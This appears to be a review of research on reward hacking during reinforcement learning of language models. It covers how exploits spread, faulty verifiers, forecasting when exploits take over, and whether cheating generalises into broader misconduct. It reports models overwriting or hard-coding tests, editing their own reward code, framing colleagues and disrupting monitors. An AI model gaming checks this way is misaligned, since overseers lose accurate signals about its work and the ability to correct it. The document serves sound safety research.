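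### Twenty-six exploits instead of one

Khalifa and colleagues' models could use the same trick on every puzzle. EleutherAI built a more varied environment with 26 types of exploit, each of which works on its own faulty verifier. Some exploits are trivial, such as adding a particular string as a comment. Others are hard even for strong open models, such as changing the test inputs so that the verifier computes an expected answer the program already knows. Each problem description contains a hint, disguised as a specification, log or error message, from which a model could in principle work out the exploit.

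EleutherAI mostly trained the 8B and 14B versions of Qwen 3, which were slow to learn exploits unless the prompt asked for them. Giving the models several attempts with feedback, changing the mix of exploits and adjusting the training settings made little difference.

A second, secure verifier scored the same programs. The gap between its rewards and those of the faulty verifiers should show how much reward came from exploits. In the run EleutherAI describes, this gap grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. Even this gap overstates the cheating, because many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts with bugs that the faulty verifier's tests had missed.

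EleutherAI then switched its reinforcement learning research to GPT-OSS because it mainly wanted to produce reward hacking that it could study, and GPT-OSS had used unfamiliar exploits unprompted after fine-tuning on just 371 examples. That is a sensible choice, but it means that published experiments probably overrepresent models and environments in which exploits spread easily.

### Verifiers that make mistakes

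Several other studies report that reinforcement learning still works when the verifier sometimes rewards wrong answers. Whether this is reassuring about exploits depends on whether the verifier errs at random or passes the same wrong answer every time.

#### Random mistakes

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems. In their main experiment, they sometimes reversed the test results for a whole group of rollouts, so that wrong programs earned reward and correct ones did not. They chose the affected groups at random each time a problem came up.

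With no reversals, the model ended with an average test score of 0.890. Reversing up to 20% of groups lowered the score by less than 1 percentage point, but the 95% confidence interval for the drop at 20% extends to 2.9 points, so the true drop could be somewhat larger. Reversing 30% lowered the score by about 2 points, and reversing 40% or more lowered it substantially.

A reversal changes the sign of every advantage in the group. If it happens with probability *p*, the average update is 1 − 2*p* times its normal size. At *p* = 20% the factor is 0.6, so training still moves in the right direction, but more slowly.

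*Rate or Fate?* reaches a similar conclusion with random errors in individual rollouts. In its theory, the outcome depends on *J*, the share of correct answers that earn reward minus the share of wrong answers that do. Correct answers become more common when *J* is positive, and wrong answers do when it is negative. The researchers tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems for 1,410 steps, with five runs per setting. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

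| Correct programs rewarded | Wrong programs rewarded | *J* | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The theory also predicts that every run with a positive *J* will eventually reach the same accuracy. The experiment does not settle this, because the runs ended while the accuracies were still far apart.

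In both sets of random errors, every wrong program has the same chance of earning reward, so the model can't gain by choosing one over another. Editing a test file, however, always earns as much as a correct program. The invented model from the start failed honestly 398 times in 1,000 attempts and edited the test file twice. If its verifier makes no other mistakes, it rewards 2 of the 400 wrong answers, so *J* is 0.995, which is almost perfect. If edits later replaced all the honest failures, *J* would fall to zero without any change to the verifier. *Rate or Fate?* allows for such changes in its equations, but its experiments kept the error rates fixed.

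Plesner and colleagues say that their random errors do not represent persistent blind spots. They also ran two experiments in which a language model predicted whether each program would pass its tests. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best score during training was 0.871, compared with 0.900 with the real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 after 39 steps and then fell to 0.652, even as the judge's rewards kept rising. This would be expected if the model were learning to exploit the weaker judge, but the researchers did only one run with each judge and did not identify a specific exploit.

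#### The same mistake every time

Other studies find that consistent errors do more damage. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) introduced chosen patterns of error into a simple task and found that some only delayed learning, while others stopped it early or made performance collapse. The overall error rate and *J* both predicted these outcomes poorly. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) challenges the earlier evidence of robustness, arguing that some of the supposedly wrong answers in the training data were correct.

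*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that differences in the type of error, the training conditions and the compute budget explain most of the contradictions. It recommends measuring a verifier's errors on the model's own responses at the start and end of training. The second measurement would show the fall in *J* in the invented example.

#### Weak tests from a real dataset

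Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied consistent errors that nobody had planted. Python problems in the MBPP dataset come with about three tests each, and some wrong programs pass them all. An extended version of the dataset adds about 100 tests per problem. Zhang trained models on the same 250 problems with either the original tests or the extra ones, and chose the main comparisons before collecting the data. The models were Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and Llama 3.2 1B. Each model had five runs of 400 steps with each set of tests.

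About 14.5% of the programs rewarded in the first quarter of Qwen's training failed the extra tests, compared with 15.2% in the last quarter, a difference small enough to be chance. The share was also flat for Llama and fell slightly for DeepSeek. Training with the weaker tests lowered Qwen's score on new problems by only 0.2 percentage points, with a 90% interval from a gain of 0.4 to a loss of 0.7.

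Zhang examined all 2,821 cases from the Qwen runs, classified 47.6% as real bugs, and attributed the rest to causes such as faulty extra tests and time limits. The models already made most of the same mistakes before any reinforcement learning. Zhang concludes that training selected existing errors and did not teach the models to exploit the tests.

The exploit stayed rare when training continued to 800 steps. DeepSeek's results were precise enough to rule out all but a slow rise in the exploit rate. Llama's results were too imprecise for that, and the experiment would have missed a rise of four percentage points about 63% of the time.

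This is good evidence about ordinary bugs in short training runs, but those bugs differ from a rare exploit in two ways. The wrong programs were already common at the start. They were also specific to each problem, so learning one did not help with the next. On the problem with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. Under Li and colleagues' theory, such errors should spread less than a trick that works everywhere.

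Each error also had few chances to be reinforced in these runs. Zhang's counts imply about 6,400 rollouts per 400-step run, or 800 groups of eight, so each of the 250 problems came up only about three times, or about six times in the longer runs. By comparison, Wong and colleagues' first runs used about 51,000 rollouts, nearly all of which could reinforce the same exploit.

### What kept the exploit rare

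Short training only partly explains why the exploit stayed rare. Khalifa and colleagues' contaminated models began to cheat within 100 steps, and the runs without fine-tuning lasted about 470 steps or more. That was long enough for an exploit with a starting rate near 1% to take over, but perhaps not for a much rarer one. By the growth times calculated earlier for groups of 16, an exploit that starts at 0.001% takes nearly 800 times as long to become common as one that starts at 1%, and none of these experiments ran nearly that long.

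EleutherAI's results are the best evidence that a lack of exploration matters. But asking the models to look for exploits may also have made cheating seem acceptable, so it is hard to say how much of the difference came from exploration. A lack of exploration cannot explain Zhang's results, since those models earned reward from wrong programs from the first steps.

Honest success limited cheating in several experiments, including the runs in which Wu and Tang varied how many correct rollouts could contribute to training. In Khalifa and colleagues' runs, the two models that learned to cheat without fine-tuning did so when their honest performance stopped improving. But after fine-tuning on data that included a few hacks, Qwen2.5-7B switched from honest solutions that already worked to an exploit that earned the same reward.

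Reducing the reward for the exploit was more effective. Khalifa and colleagues subtracted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 from the reward for a detected hack, and each penalty kept cheating below 20% while honest performance continued to improve. Instructions not to edit the tests reduced cheating even faster, but the stricter version also reduced honest success to zero.

Earlier training data has the strongest experimental support as an explanation, because removing the roughly 187 hacks was enough to keep Qwen2.5-7B from cheating. But its effect varies between models, since Llama 3.1 8B was trained with the same hacks and the same method, and its exploit rate stayed near zero. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that something in Llama's original training made it resistant, but they did not test what that was.

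## Forecasting the exploit rate before or early in training

Researchers can sometimes predict before a training run begins when an exploit will take over, but they need more than the starting exploit rate. The most accurate method so far also uses ten earlier training runs of a smaller model on the same problems with the same loophole, so it works only for loopholes the developer already knows about.

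### What the starting rate leaves out

Prime Intellect found that rarer words took longer to take over, but it changed only the rewarded word in those runs. Deng and colleagues varied much more. Their 325 runs cover 33 recipes. Each recipe combines a starting policy, an ordered set of problems, and settings such as the learning rate and the number of rollouts per problem. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters. In 305 runs, the model could overwrite the tests. In the other 20, the verifier ran only the example tests printed in the prompt, so the model could pass by hard-coding their answers.

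Onset in these runs depended on the training recipe as well as the starting rate, and a higher starting rate did not always lead to earlier onset. More rollouts could make onset earlier, presumably because training sampled the rare exploit sooner. Putting the easiest problems first also led to earlier onset than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems, where few honest solutions compete with the exploit, until the end.

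A theoretical result helps explain why counting exploits is not enough. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study an idealised form of training in which each update follows the average gradient exactly. For hacks, correct responses and rejected responses, they work out the direction in which the model's weights would have to move to make that group more likely. If *h*, *g* and *n* are those directions and *q* is the hack share, the hack share grows when

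(*h* − *g*) · (*g* − *n*) + *q* |*h* − *g*|² > 0

The first term is positive if changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct responses. The second term is never negative, and it grows with the hack share if the directions stay the same. When hacks are very rare, the second term is usually small, so the outcome depends mostly on the first, which a count of exploits doesn't measure. Both terms change as the model learns, so a model that doesn't meet the condition when it is tested can meet it later in training.

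### Simulating a training run

SimHack avoids modelling the weights. It keeps a table of how likely the model is to produce a correct program, a hack or anything else on each problem, and simulates how training changes the table:

1. The researchers sample many responses from the starting policy to estimate the initial probabilities for each problem.
2. At each simulated step, SimHack takes the problems that the recipe schedules and draws outcomes at random from their current probabilities.
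3. It compares the reward for each outcome with the rewards for others on the same problem, as GRPO does.
4. It updates the probabilities for every problem, including those it did not draw.
5. It repeats these steps to the end of the run, then simulates the whole run again, 100 times in the main experiment, to get a distribution of onsets.

The fourth step contains what SimHack has to learn. Leaving out a smoothing term, the update is

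Δ(next step) = (1 + η*A*) × Δ(this step) + η*b*

Here η is the learning rate, and Δ is the change in the log-odds of a behaviour on one problem since training began, relative to the "anything else" category. The multiplicative effect *A* strengthens or weakens changes that training has already made. The additive effect *b* raises or lowers the log-odds regardless of earlier changes. Since Δ is zero at the start, a hack on one problem can first spread to others only through *b*.

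Both effects depend on the outcomes SimHack has just drawn, and the researchers fit both effects to real training runs, called reference runs. With 992 problems, representing each problem's effect on every other separately would take nearly a million numbers. SimHack instead gives each problem two short lists of numbers, one for its influence on other problems and one for its sensitivity to them.

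#### How accurate the forecasts were

Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of the 0.6B model, all with the same recipe, and used it to predict onset for the 4B model under eight recipes. They trained the 4B model ten times with each recipe to check the predictions. For comparison, they used five of the ten real runs to predict the other five.

| Measure | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
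| Average error in median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Loss when predicting early onsets | 7.9% | 8.3% |

The comparison makes five real runs look worse at forecasting than they are, which helps explain how a simulation could beat real runs of the same recipe. When the runs with early onsets happen to fall in one half of the ten, the runs with late onsets fall in the other, which exaggerates the difference between the halves. If the researchers had used means instead of medians, a forecast equal to the mean of all ten runs would have had exactly half the error of the five-run forecast. Medians follow this rule only roughly, but half of 23.5% is 11.8%, so SimHack did about as well as a forecast based on all ten results, including the five it was tested on.

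SimHack's advantage nearly disappears for early onsets, which matter most to a developer deciding how long they can safely train. The last row of the table scores predictions of the step by which a fifth of runs have reached onset, and penalises predicting too late more heavily than too early. Predictions from five real runs scored better than SimHack's on three of the eight recipes.

Another recipe, with a lower learning rate, gave zero error for both methods, probably because few or none of its runs reached onset. When a run never reached onset, the researchers recorded its last training step as the onset. Without that recipe, the average errors are 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for five real runs.

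The ten reference runs took about 133 hours on an A100, a data-centre chip, while a single 4B run took about 49. SimHack therefore takes less compute than three real runs, not counting the compute needed to estimate the starting probabilities. Estimating them for the test-overwriting loophole required sampling 1,024 responses to each of the 992 problems, or about a million in total. An average training run in the dataset generated about 59,000 responses, although sampling without updating the weights takes less compute per response. One set of estimates can be used for every recipe that shares a starting policy. Training five real runs for each of the eight recipes would take about 1,960 hours.

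#### Delaying onset

SimHack can also help developers choose between training recipes. Deng and colleagues simulated various orderings of the same problems and picked four of their own designs that looked promising. In real training, models given these orderings reached onset 96.6% later on average than models given four simpler ones (random, easiest first, most hackable first and most hackable last). They were also slightly better at solving problems honestly before onset, with a relative gain of 4.7%. The delay is useful to a developer who plans to stop before onset, but it doesn't show that the exploit would stay rare in a longer run.

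#### A rare shortcut that overtook a common one

In the runs where the verifier checked only the example tests, many of the wrong programs at the start were ordinary attempts that happened to pass the examples. Programs that clearly hard-coded the answers were much rarer at first, but they came to dominate training. One such program, for a problem about colouring a grid, returned fixed answers for three inputs and zero for nearly everything else.

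This fits the theory about exploits that many tasks reward, because hard-coding the examples works whenever the prompt includes them, while ordinary bugs differ from problem to problem. A tester who counted all false passes together would have measured mostly ordinary bugs and learned little about the hard-coding that later dominated.

Developers can use SimHack's additive effect to look for such behaviour. The researchers ranked the problems by how much a hack on each one increased hacking on the others. Sample responses to the top three problems all contained hard-coding or similar shortcuts, so a developer could inspect problems like these before training.

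### Signs in the first steps of training

Early training may reveal which exploits will spread quickly. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on open-ended tasks judged by a language model. A second judge added a bonus whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as particular words, self-praise or a blessing. They tested four features on each of two datasets, and the model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings.

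For those six, they looked back at the first 60 steps and divided the odds of the feature among responses that succeeded at the task by its odds among those that failed. An odds ratio above 1 means the feature tended to accompany real success. They defined onset as the step when the bonus had clearly separated the total reward from the task score and the feature had become common among high-scoring responses.

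| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instruction following | Output format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health questions | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health questions | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

Within each dataset, a higher ratio went with an earlier onset. The order would match this well in both datasets by chance one time in 36. A feature that accompanies good answers gets reinforced along with them, even before the model gains much from the bonus itself. "Tuesday" may have spread slowly in Prime Intellect's forest stories because it did not tend to accompany good answers.

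The odds ratio is still unproven as a forecast, because the researchers found the pattern after the runs had finished. The pattern also does not explain the two settings where the exploit never spread. The researchers suspect that the rewarded features were too rare there for the model to discover in time. The odds ratio can also give little warning, since one onset came only eight steps after the 60-step window closed.

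The same experiments suggest that developers could run a quick test before training by asking the model to perform the exploit. When asked, Qwen3-4B produced the requested format in only 66% of attempts, but it produced each of the other features in at least 95%. On the instruction-following data, the format exploit also grew unusually slowly after onset, taking about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30% of high-scoring responses, whatever the size of the bonus. How reliably a model performs an exploit when asked may therefore help predict how fast the exploit spreads once the model has discovered it.

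### Estimating exploits too rare to count

Importance sampling estimates the probability of a rare event by sampling from an altered model that produces the event more often, then correcting for the alteration. EleutherAI tried this with GPT-OSS 20B on its coding problems with 26 types of exploit, hoping to detect a growing tendency to hack before any hacks appeared.

It first fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploits with no reasoning attached. When this copy, called the donor, was allowed to reason, it still used exploits about a third of the time, and its reasoning usually mentioned the intention. EleutherAI then gave the opening words of that reasoning to the original model and let it finish the response. Each exploit that followed received the weight

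probability of the opening under the original model / probability of the opening under the donor

Suppose the donor writes a certain opening once in 100 responses and the original model writes it once in a million. An exploit that follows this opening then counts as one ten-thousandth of an exploit. The average weighted count estimates how often the original model would use the exploit without help.

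EleutherAI applied the method to checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved as it learned to hack. It trained the model by fine-tuning on examples of exploits rather than by reinforcement learning, which allowed more experiments and gave a more predictable learning curve. It also sampled directly from each checkpoint to check the estimates.

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Rate from direct sampling |
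|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |

At the first three checkpoints, the estimates were too low by factors of roughly 60 to 100,000. Underestimates are dangerous because they make training look safe. At the first estimated rate, a run of 59,000 rollouts would almost certainly contain no exploits, but at the measured rate it would contain about 17 on average. Estimates can also be too high, as the impossible 140% was, because a few responses with very large weights can dominate the average.

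The method is unbiased in theory, but in practice it misses exploits that begin differently from the donor's. EleutherAI searched the reasoning behind real exploits for words such as "cheat" and "bypass". At checkpoint 15, no such words appeared in the reasoning for 62.5% of 56 exploits, but by checkpoint 44 that share had fallen to 16.7% of 192. Early exploits mostly looked like accidents that followed innocent reasoning, while the donor's openings led the model towards deliberate exploits. A tester who searches only for deliberate cheating could therefore miss the first exploits that training would reward.

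#### The trend was more useful than the level

EleutherAI had more success using the change in its estimates over the first few checkpoints to predict which exploits would later exceed a rate of 10%. Its score for these predictions was the chance that an exploit that passed 10% would rank above one that did not, so guessing would score 0.5. The score was 0.90 using the first two checkpoints and 1.00 using three. When Claude Sonnet 4.6, an unrelated model, wrote the openings, the scores were 0.27 and 0.52.

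The perfect score is based on only 16 cases, six in which the exploit emerged and ten in which it did not. Two of those ten came from the model trained on exploits, and the other eight came from training on unrelated material. The method therefore mostly had to distinguish models learning to cheat from models learning something else. A developer would have the harder task of predicting which exploits will emerge within the same reinforcement learning run.

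#### Better estimates for harmful answers

Importance sampling has worked better for another kind of rare behaviour. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used it to estimate how often models with fixed weights give harmful answers to dangerous requests. The researchers altered each model by shifting its internal activity in a direction associated with compliance. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

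The rate of harmful answers may be easier to estimate than the rate of exploits, because a harmful answer often depends on a single decision to comply or refuse, whereas a model can arrive at an exploit in many ways. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not alter the model. It starts many responses and repeatedly shifts computing effort to the unfinished ones that look most likely to end in the rare event. This might catch accidental exploits that a donor model misses, provided the tester can recognise which unfinished responses are likely to lead to one.

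### A test that includes training

The test of the invented coding model gave one exploit rate and one honest success rate for 1,000 attempts at a mixture of tasks. To forecast the effect of training, a tester could start by measuring both rates for each prompt, using many samples per prompt. Angell and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of 313 dangerous requests harmfully when it gave its single most probable response. When they sampled 10,000 responses per request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful response. Sampling each prompt many times can similarly distinguish a prompt with a 2% exploit rate from one with a rate near zero.

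How often a model solves each prompt honestly determines how much competition the exploit will face. Task difficulty can also change the exploit rate itself. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle at five levels of difficulty, with loopholes available. For most models and games, the hack rate rose with difficulty without any training.

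The most direct addition is a short training run that rewards the exploit, alongside a control run with the loophole closed. One run is not enough, since four of the ten runs that Wong and colleagues did on easier problems gave a reassuring result. At that rate, the chance that five runs would all be reassuring is about 1%. Based on Deng and colleagues' average compute use, five runs would take about 245 A100-hours for a 4B model and about 67 for a 0.6B model.

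Short runs can also miss exploits that appear later. If Wang and colleagues had stopped at 100 steps, they would have seen onset in only two of the six settings where it eventually occurred. EleutherAI's slow-learning Qwen models would also have looked safe in a short run. A tester could bring on exploits sooner by first fine-tuning the model on a few examples of them, but Khalifa and colleagues found that this can change whether the model learns to cheat at all.

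The tester would then report how many runs reached onset and when, including the earliest onsets, instead of a single exploit rate. Runs that never reached onset need a separate count, since recording their last step as the onset makes them look like late failures. The report should also include failed attempts at the exploit. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *HACKTRACE* that detectors trained only on successful exploits were poor at recognising attempts, and on problems with editable tests they often ranked attempts as less suspicious than honest work.

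Some responses also need an independent check for correctness. Moya and colleagues prove that, without one, no one can tell from even a complete record of the prompts, responses, rewards and gradients whether the verifier is accepting wrong answers, because the record would be the same if every accepted answer were correct. Finally, the tester could repeat the original test on the trained model using tasks with different loopholes, to see whether it has learned one exploit or a broader tendency to exploit loopholes.

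### What a forecast can miss

The reinforcement learning forecasts cover models with at most four billion parameters, and Deng and colleagues turned off Qwen's step-by-step reasoning. They tested SimHack mainly on overwriting tests and made only one comparison for hard-coding. SimHack learns separate effects for each problem, so it can predict training on the reference runs' problems in a new order, but not training on new problems. If the small model never finds an exploit that a larger one can, the reference runs contain no examples of that exploit spreading.

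Before training, testers can ask a model to search for loopholes. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit of 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks, in which three leading models tried to cheat without seeing the verifier's code. They succeeded on 409 tasks (22%), often in several ways on the same task, so closing one loophole may leave others open.

Even when a search finds no more exploits, the model may still find some during training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a developer's account of training a language model, describes an agent that looked for exploits while engineers closed the loopholes it found, until it could find no more in any environment. The developer still checked rollouts throughout training because the model might discover shortcuts the agent had missed. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes another model whose developers also audited their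 environments before training, but made 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories during the run. Some of these repaired broken tasks, and others closed leaks, such as one that let the model find the official solution in a project's version history.

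## What spreads to other tasks once an exploit has been learned

A model that learns to exploit one set of tasks usually starts to exploit others, especially similar ones. It is much less likely to become deceptive, hostile or willing to sabotage. The two effects need different tests, because framing a colleague or giving malicious advice may not raise the model's score.

Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow training leads to broad misconduct. In *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025), models that had learned to write insecure code then asserted that humans should be enslaved.

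### From flattery to editing the reward

*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) provides an early measurement of spread. The researchers trained an assistant on a sequence of tasks with increasingly serious loopholes. The first tasks rewarded flattery of a user's political views, and later ones let the model alter a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. The researchers then gave the model access to the code that computed its reward. It edited that code in 45 of 32,768 attempts (0.14%), though no earlier task had rewarded doing so. A model that had not been trained on the earlier tasks never edited it in 100,000 attempts.

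The difference is far too large to be chance, although a test of 500 attempts would have missed the behaviour about half the time. Rewriting the reward is itself an exploit, so the experiment provides little evidence about other misconduct. Later researchers trained models on large sets of coding problems and added separate tests of character and sabotage. They also found that learning one exploit led to others much more often. For example, Khalifa and colleagues' models learned to cheat on a number puzzle and then cheated on HumanEval.

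### Learning from written examples

Some of the largest effects come from fine-tuning models on written examples of exploits. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on about 750 invented tasks, many of which had a loophole that caused only minor harm when exploited. Each task described a job, the available commands and exactly how the reward was calculated. Another model wrote the tasks and the example responses, which used the exploit whenever it increased the reward.

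The researchers then tested GPT-4.1 on tasks where the exploit would cause serious harm. It successfully exploited 78% of them, up from 28% before fine-tuning. In a second comparison, the training tasks had no oversight but the serious-harm test tasks did, and the rate rose from 23% to 50%. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini also exploited more serious-harm tasks after the first type of training, but its rate hardly changed after the second.

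All the tasks had the same structure, and every prompt told the model that it was in reinforcement learning. The results therefore show spread from mild to serious exploits within one family of tasks, but exploits might not spread in the same way between tasks that looked less alike.

Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) used more ordinary tasks in *School of Reward Hacks*. In one, the model is asked to write a thank-you note and told that the grader will count phrases such as "grateful". Models that had learned to exploit these simple tasks also exploited more realistic ones, and some, though not all, misbehaved in other ways.

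These experiments are weaker evidence about reinforcement learning. The training examples supply the exploit, so the model doesn't have to find it, and every example makes the exploit more likely, however rarely the model would have produced it on its own. Honest solutions to the same task don't compete with it. Reinforcement learning also strengthens the reasoning that led the model to the exploit, whereas GPT-4.1's examples contained no reasoning. The two methods could produce the same exploit rate on the training tasks but different behavior on other tasks.

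*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b both became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on examples of the type that Betley and colleagues had used, but that neither did after reinforcement learning that rewarded exploits. The two kinds of training differed in content as well as method, so the comparison can't show that the method alone caused the difference.

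### Four models trained at AISI

Anthropic's 2025 paper on reward hacking in production training prompted researchers to try similar experiments on open models. Golechha, Black and Bloom at AISI published the first of these in March 2026, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion.

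The models were trained on competitive programming problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them. Any of three exploits could make the tests report a pass on every problem. The models learned about the exploits in one of two ways. In the prompted setting, the instructions described the exploits and asked the model not to use them. In the document setting, the model was first trained on about 70,000 artificial articles, papers and blog posts that described the exploits, and the instructions during reinforcement learning did not mention them.

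All four models learned to exploit the problems in most of the prompted runs. In the document setting, all four used the exploits extremely rarely before reinforcement learning unless the prompt encouraged them. Both Olmo models still learned to exploit the problems during training, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

The researchers tested for other misconduct soon after exploitation peaked. The table gives the share of responses that their judge rated misaligned. It covers some of the worst prompted runs they found and every document run in which the model learned to exploit.

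| Setting and model | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor | Questions about alignment | Betley and colleagues' questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, Olmo 7B | 18% | 1% | 3% | 2.1% |
| Prompted, Olmo 32B | 27% | 7% | 3% | 1.2% |
| Prompted, GPT-OSS 20B | 4% | 18% | 1% | 1.3% |
| Documents, Olmo 7B, first run | 65% | 4% | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| Documents, Olmo 7B, second run | 39% | 10% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
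| Documents, Olmo 32B, first run | 25% | 9% | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| Documents, Olmo 32B, second run | 15% | 15% | 1.5% | 2.7% |

Most of the misconduct appeared when the model had a chance to frame a colleague or disrupt a monitor. Misconduct rates were low on both question sets, including the one designed to reveal emergent misalignment. The model that framed a colleague most often gave few hostile answers when asked about its views.

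To isolate the effect of learning the exploits, Golechha and colleagues repeated the training with the exploits disabled. In the prompted setting, most of the models that had learned to exploit did worse on the two tests of conduct than these controls, but GPT-OSS 120B hardly differed from its control. In the document setting, Olmo 32B did clearly worse than its control. The result for Olmo 7B is less certain, despite its 65%, because its control had also become more prone to misconduct.

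The researchers also report an overall score for each run, such as 12.8% for the first Olmo 7B run with documents. The scores match the sum of the four test rates divided by six, apparently because two tests that the researchers dropped still count as zeros. Dividing by four instead gives 19.3% for that run. Neither average is very informative, since one test accounts for more than four fifths of the total.

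### Training without documents or hints

In June 2026, Yudelson and Ivanov reported much less misconduct. Their models found the exploits without being told about them, during reinforcement learning on varied coding environments. The researchers ordered the tasks to make discovery easier. Many exploits worked on only some tasks, so a model needed several strategies.

On tasks outside their training, the models cheated more than the originals did. This was true in chess against a strong engine, on the tasks from *School of Reward Hacks*, and on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding problems whose tests contradict the instructions. In another new environment, where a model could gain by taking more processors than it was allowed, exploitation rose steadily as training progressed, and the models found exploits that the researchers had not anticipated.

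But the models exploited coding tasks much more often than other tasks, and Kimi never discovered the exploits in one set of coding environments that it trained on. In a maze task, the models could find the file that computed their score and see that the score was easy to game. They usually didn't look, but they used the exploit the few times they did. On many tasks, the models tried only the first exploit they came up with.

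Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models learned a set of techniques and a mild preference for using them, rather than a general drive to maximise reward. A general drive should have raised exploitation fairly evenly wherever a score was available. Their training slightly penalised length, which might have discouraged the models from exploring. They acknowledge that longer or better-tuned training might produce a more consistent tendency.

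Other misconduct was almost absent, both in behaviour and in answers about character, with rates near zero on the six tests from Anthropic's work. The one exception was Kimi, which sometimes disrupted a monitor, but it had also done so before training.

#### Further tests of how far exploits spread

*It's Just a Small Weapon* used some of the same environments to train GPT-OSS 20B. The model's exploit rate on a held-out ImpossibleBench coding set rose from 3% to 38%. It took harmful actions slightly more often in simulated workplace scenarios, but severe misconduct of the type Betley and colleagues had found stayed near zero. A version of the model that had first gone through character training also lied more often after learning to exploit. But lying also rose after reinforcement learning on ordinary bug-fixing tasks, so the exploits may not have been the cause.

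Training on one narrow task can also lead to exploits on other tasks. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on software repairs scored from reports about the repair. The reported scores approached their maximum while the real repairs got worse. Shen then tested the model on 25 tasks from an outside benchmark that includes games such as Wordle and Minesweeper. The benchmark's checks flagged exploits in 68% of the trained model's runs and 32% of the original's. Shen presents the tasks as illustrations, so these rates may not represent the whole benchmark.

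Ordinary reinforcement learning need not make a model seek reward in general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tested versions of Olmo 3 from before and after its standard reinforcement learning, which used automatic checks. The test, from Højmark and colleagues, uses artificial documents to teach a model that its grader wants one thing and another authority, such as its users, wants something else, then measures whose wishes the model follows. Olmo 3 did not show the shift toward the grader that Højmark and colleagues found in their own models. However, its training had no planted loopholes, and a model could still learn particular exploits without seeking reward in general.

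### Do the documents and prompts explain the difference?

The two replications' results differ less than their titles suggest. GPT-OSS 120B, the only model used in both, learned to exploit coding tasks each time with little or no increase in other misconduct. Its misconduct score fell when the AISI researchers accidentally combined the documents with the prompts. The difference therefore comes mostly from the Olmo models and GPT-OSS 20B, which Yudelson and Ivanov did not train.

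The documents probably contributed to the misconduct, since they raised the misconduct score in Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B before any reinforcement learning. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that the documents might teach a model that reward hacking is one trait of a malicious character, so that learning to exploit would bring out the character's other traits.

But the AISI results don't show a consistent effect from the documents. Olmo 7B framed a colleague in 18% of responses after prompted training and in 39% and 65% after training with documents. For Olmo 32B, the rate was 27% with prompts and 15% and 25% with documents. Misconduct also rose in the prompted runs, so the documents can't be necessary for it.

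The prompts might have had a similar effect, because a model that learns an exploit it was asked not to use is also learning to disobey. Yudelson and Ivanov tested this by adding a warning, partway through training, that reward hacking was evil and that the model must never do it. Exploitation dropped briefly and then recovered, and other misconduct barely changed over about 50 more steps of training. The models never mentioned the warning. This makes disobedience alone a less likely explanation, but the models had already learned to exploit when the warning first appeared, and a model that disobeys from the start while learning the exploit might generalize differently.

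The number of exploits could matter too, but researchers disagree about whether more exploits lead to more or less misconduct. Golechha and colleagues expect more misconduct from varied exploits, because a model can memorise three tricks but might need a general motive to find many. Yudelson and Ivanov used more varied exploits and saw less misconduct. They suggest that variety may teach separate techniques, while a few universal tricks encourage the model to see itself as a cheater. They say they came up with this explanation after seeing the results.

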